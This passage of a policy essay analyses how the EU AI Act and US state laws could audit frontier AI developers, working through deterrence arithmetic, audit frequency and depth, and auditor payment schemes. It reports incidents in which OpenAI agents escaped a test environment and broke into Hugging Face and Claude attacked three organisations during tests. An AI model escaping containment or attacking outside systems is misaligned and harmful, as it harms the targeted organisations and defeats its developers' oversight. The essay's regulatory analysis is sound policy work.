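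An alert does not establish that a company broke the law, and the panel cannot fine a company or order it to hand over documents. A request for confidential information from a company needs the support of at least 20 panel members, and the AI Office can still refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. A false alert leads only to further questions, so the panel has less reason to require broad agreement before issuing one than a body that rules on violations.

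| Step | Who decides | Article of the AI Act | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Majority of the Scientific Panel | 90 | None |
| Request for information | Commission | 91 | Several rounds since August |
| Evaluation of a model | Commission, with independent experts if it wishes | 92 | None |
| Fine | Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | 101 | None |

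A request for information is like the quick check a hospital can make before a full audit. The Commission must set a deadline and warn the company that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, which is the step most like an audit. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that the detailed rules for evaluations, which cover technical access and the selection of outside experts, took effect on 10 August 2026. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft rules, the Commission could demand access to source code, the servers that host a model and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

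If the Commission decides that a provider has broken the rules, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before it decides. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission has done with these powers

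The Commission had planned to use the panel's alerts to help monitor models in the year before it gained full investigative powers in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so no alerts could be raised for the first ten months of that year.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. A missing summary is an unusually good flag because it takes the regulator almost no effort to find every company that has not published one, while most failures of safety practice leave no such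 public trace.

The more serious cases began after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies how many such incidents had occurred and whether any had affected the EU. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) points to 6 November as the date of the questions, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* gives October.

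The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a summary from late November, says the panel contributed questions to these requests and mentions no qualified alert. The Commission therefore did not need an alert to start asking questions. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that both companies had replied by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

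Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Any regime that acts only on a signal has this weakness, and here much of the signal comes from journalists and the audited companies, who cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

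It is also unclear whether the Act applies. It exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the rules cover models that escape a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. But Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of developing their most capable models, a duty that would mean little if it began only at release.

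### What it takes to deter a large developer

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion, so that the maximum EU fine is $900 million. It could gain $200 million by skipping safety work that the law requires, perhaps because it could release a model months earlier. Auditors convict 70% of the violators they examine (d = 0.7) and 2% of the compliant companies (e = 0.02). If the regulator has no flags and chooses developers at random, violating raises the chance of conviction by 0.68 times the audit rate. To deter the violation, the audit rate must therefore be at least 200 / (0.68 × 900), or about 33%.

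The answer depends heavily on the gain and the total loss. A convicted developer might also lose access to the EU market for some time, since the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The last column assumes this would cost another $2.1 billion, bringing the penalty S to $3 billion.

| Gain from violating | Audit rate needed, fine only | Audit rate needed, fine and lost market access |
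|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 16% | 5% |
| $200 million | 33% | 10% |
| $400 million | 65% | 20% |
| $600 million | 98% | 29% |
| $1 billion | Impossible | 49% |

If the fine is the only penalty, no audit rate can deter a violation that gains a developer more than $612 million. That limit could matter in a race between developers, where a few months' lead may be worth more than a year's fine. The threat of losing market access raises the limit to about $2 billion, but only if developers believe the Commission would actually deprive European customers of a model they use.

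The maximum fine is also an optimistic assumption, because the Act requires fines to be proportionate. A first offender might expect $300 million instead of $900 million, and the regulator would then have to audit 98% of developers a year to deter the same $200 million gain. Delay also raises the required rate, from 33% to 43% if the company pays the full $900 million three years later and discounts future costs at 10% a year.

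Legal doubt weakens deterrence as a smaller fine would. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that a court will exclude internal tests from the Act, its expected penalty for a violation during such tests halves, and the required audit rate doubles to 65%. The Commission and the courts could therefore change every developer's incentives without any more audits by settling the question in one case.

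### Waiting for a signal or following a schedule

Suppose the regulator audits a developer only after a signal, such as an incident report, a leak or an expert alert, and always audits after one. If 60% of violations and 5% of compliant years produce a signal, violating raises the chance of conviction by about 42 percentage points, which is enough to deter gains of up to $377 million. The policy would also cost little, because with six developers that all comply, the regulator would carry out about one audit every three years.

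Deterrence is much weaker if developers can suppress the signal. If only 10% of violations are discovered, the policy deters only violations worth up to about $62 million to the developer, so the developer with $200 million at stake will violate. As with firms that can hide a problem from an audit, a duty to report incidents helps only if hiding one costs the company more than reporting it.

With the same auditors, auditing every developer annually deters violations that would gain a developer up to $612 million, even if no violator triggers a signal. This requires six audits a year, nearly all of them of compliant companies. At an invented cost of $10 million per audit, annual audits cost $60 million a year, compared with $3 million for audits triggered by signals. The extra $57 million is small compared with what a developer could gain, so annual audits are the better choice unless signals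 are very reliable.

A schedule also makes it easier for the regulator to carry out the audits it has promised. Under the AI Act, the Commission decides case by case whether to investigate, and each decision about an American company is also a diplomatic matter. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. When a statute requires an annual audit of every developer, as the Illinois law does from 2028, no official has to justify choosing a particular company.

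The penalty matters as much as the frequency of audits. SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Under that cap, even a guaranteed annual audit would deter a single violation only if the violation gained the company less than $680,000. A small fine can still have an effect if customers, insurers or investors react to the finding, in which case S is mainly the business the company loses.

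Two California proposals take other approaches. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Losing that defence would then serve as the penalty for failing. If the defence were worth $50 million a year to a developer, the threat of losing it would deter gains of up to $34 million. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct, so auditors would have had something to lose if they did poor work.

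### Why a handful of developers is not a sample

With 10,000 customers, an audit rate of 33% produces a steady flow of work, and the results are good evidence about the customers who weren't audited. With six developers, it means two audits a year. If the regulator drew each developer independently, it would have a 9% chance of auditing nobody in a given year. It can avoid this by always drawing two of the six, but that doesn't solve the deeper problems.

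If a regulator audits two of six developers, clean results are weak evidence about the other four, because the companies differ in their models, staff and security. The regulator also cannot estimate a violation rate from so few cases. Suppose it audited all six every year for five years and found no violations. Even if its auditors recognised every violation, the true rate could still be almost 10% a year at the 95% confidence level.

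Losses also don't average out across so few developers. A company that misses one fraudulent account in 10,000 loses little, but a regulator that misses one serious violation among six developers may have missed the only one that mattered. If sampling would save a few tens of millions of dollars in audit costs and a single missed violation might do far more damage, there is little reason to leave any developer out. The audit rate is then 100%, and the regulator has to decide how thorough each audit should be, how much of the year it should cover, and which events should trigger the next audit early.

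An audit deters more if it covers the whole year. Suppose a violation lasts one month. An auditor who arrives on a random day and examines only the company's current practices has a one-in-twelve chance of arriving while the violation is under way, so the audit deters gains of up to $51 million. If the auditor can also examine reliable records for the past year, the audit again deters gains of up to $612 million.

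### How deep an audit should go

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice; relies heavily on what the company provides and speaks mainly to one system | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
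| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible; early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; research and later pilots |

The levels matter most when a company hides something. Suppose an AAL-1 audit detects 20% of deliberately concealed violations and an AAL-2 audit detects 50%, with e still at 2%. We invented these detection rates because nobody has measured them. An annual AAL-1 audit would then deter violations that gain the company up to $162 million, so our developer would still violate, while an annual AAL-2 audit would deter those that gain it up to $432 million. A law that requires an annual audit without setting its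 depth might therefore achieve nothing, even if companies fully comply with it.

For deeper audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. This approach would have given auditors reason to examine the test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic before any agent escaped, however the courts rule on the AI Act.

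They also propose checking different things at different frequencies. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, at regular intervals and return after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor for changes in how a model behaves or how the company has configured it. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. A developer may update a model within weeks, so an annual certificate could otherwise remain in force after the model it describes has changed.

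Embedded evaluators go further toward continuous review. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary.

An evaluator who is present all year can notice a violation that lasts only a month, and can learn which questions to ask. But someone who shares an office with the staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. The pledges alone create no penalty, so deterrence depends on whether embedded evaluators are allowed to report violations to a regulator or the public, and whether the company can end the arrangement afterwards. A regulator could make the pledges far more valuable by settling those terms than by adding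 evaluators.

### Paying auditors when there is nothing to catch

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly after several changes, including that factories no longer chose and paid them. When an authority pays auditors instead, it must decide what to pay them for. Bova et al. (2024) study this question in *Both eyes open*, using a model of 50 private auditors and 50 AI companies.

Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies but loses 1 without government support. A low-quality auditor breaks even and detects nothing. The government cannot tell them apart, but companies see the auditor's choice before they decide whether to develop AI safely. Unsafe development is faster, so a company that chooses it is more likely to bring a new capability to market first.

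The government can pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova et al. call an Adversarial Incentive. It can instead pay every auditor and take the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company, which they call a Vigilant Incentive. The table shows what auditors earn under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Refundable payment, high-quality auditor | Refundable payment, low-quality auditor |
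|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. A good auditor deters the companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and collects no bounty. It then loses money and stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty does not help, because the auditor never collects it. With refundable payments, the good auditor earns 0.2 because the companies behave safely, while the poor one has to give the money back.

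If poor auditors detect nothing, the scheme works when the payment exceeds the extra cost of a good audit. In simulations where auditors and companies copy whoever is doing well, bounties had almost no effect, while refundable payments led many auditors to invest and made companies safer. The improvement was incomplete because, when companies are safe whatever the auditor does, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. Combining the two schemes did worse than refundable payments alone.

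Refundable payments require the government to find out what the auditors missed. Suppose a thorough audit costs $4 million more than a superficial one. If the government always learns of a missed violation, a refundable payment of slightly more than $4 million is enough. If it learns of only half, the payment has to exceed $8 million, because a superficial auditor will keep the money half the time. The Commission's difficulty in getting a complete list of incidents suggests the second case is closer to reality. So a government that pays auditors this way still needs its own staff to investigate incidents.

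The model's market is also larger than the real one. Bova et al. find that the benefits weaken when there are only about ten AI companies, but that reducing the number of auditors to ten makes no difference. They also assume that the government can require every company to use an auditor. An authority that supervises only a few developers might do better to assess each audit directly, by repeating part of it, than to rely on auditors learning from one another's profits.

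### Cost, secrets and a shortage of auditors

Bova et al. note that technical audits of the most advanced AI systems are very expensive and need scarce expertise. A $10 million audit is 0.03% of turnover for a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, but 5% for one with $200 million. Mandatory audits could therefore drive small competitors out of the market and strengthen the largest companies. Legislators can address this by covering only the largest developers, or by requiring less thorough audits of the others, as the assurance levels would allow.

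Delaying a release for an audit may do more harm than the expense of the audit. If every release had to wait two months for approval, users would lose two months of a useful product, and a developer in another country might overtake the one that waited. Bova et al. find that when the risks are low and safety precautions slow development a lot, effective auditors make society worse off by deterring companies from taking risks worth taking. This objection to audits is much weaker when auditors work alongside a company and stop a release only if they find a problem.

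Confidentiality is harder to resolve. An auditor who knows how a model works, or can copy its weights, is another person spies or criminals could target. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities in the spring of 2026, journalists asked how officials would keep it secure, and a spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with security firms that try to break into their systems. They suggest that only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and that the public receive a redacted report.

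These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but a company that decides what is too sensitive to share can also hide a violation. The auditor should therefore be able to appeal any refusal to the regulator, and should report the number of refusals. The same tension will arise under the EU rules on evaluations. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that the draft needed "significant improvements".

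Qualified auditors are also scarce. Seven people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, including Brundage, are on the European Commission's list of Scientific Panel members, which suggests that the pool is small. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Making them wait a long time before auditing a former employer protects independence but worsens the shortage. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation for auditors, legal protection for those who act in good faith, and consortia in which organisations pool their expertise.

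The small number of frontier developers makes audits easier to staff. If three competent teams each need four months per audit, they can complete nine audits a year. That is enough for six frontier developers, but not for the more than 30 companies that the Commission asked about their training data. A narrow law could start with existing auditors, while a broad one would probably lead to superficial audits.

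A superficial audit can be worse than none if customers and officials trust the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an independent body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants who audit US listed companies. This body could test auditors by planting known faults in copies of a developer's records or in test versions of its models, with the developer's agreement, as a company tests its reviewers with hidden cases.
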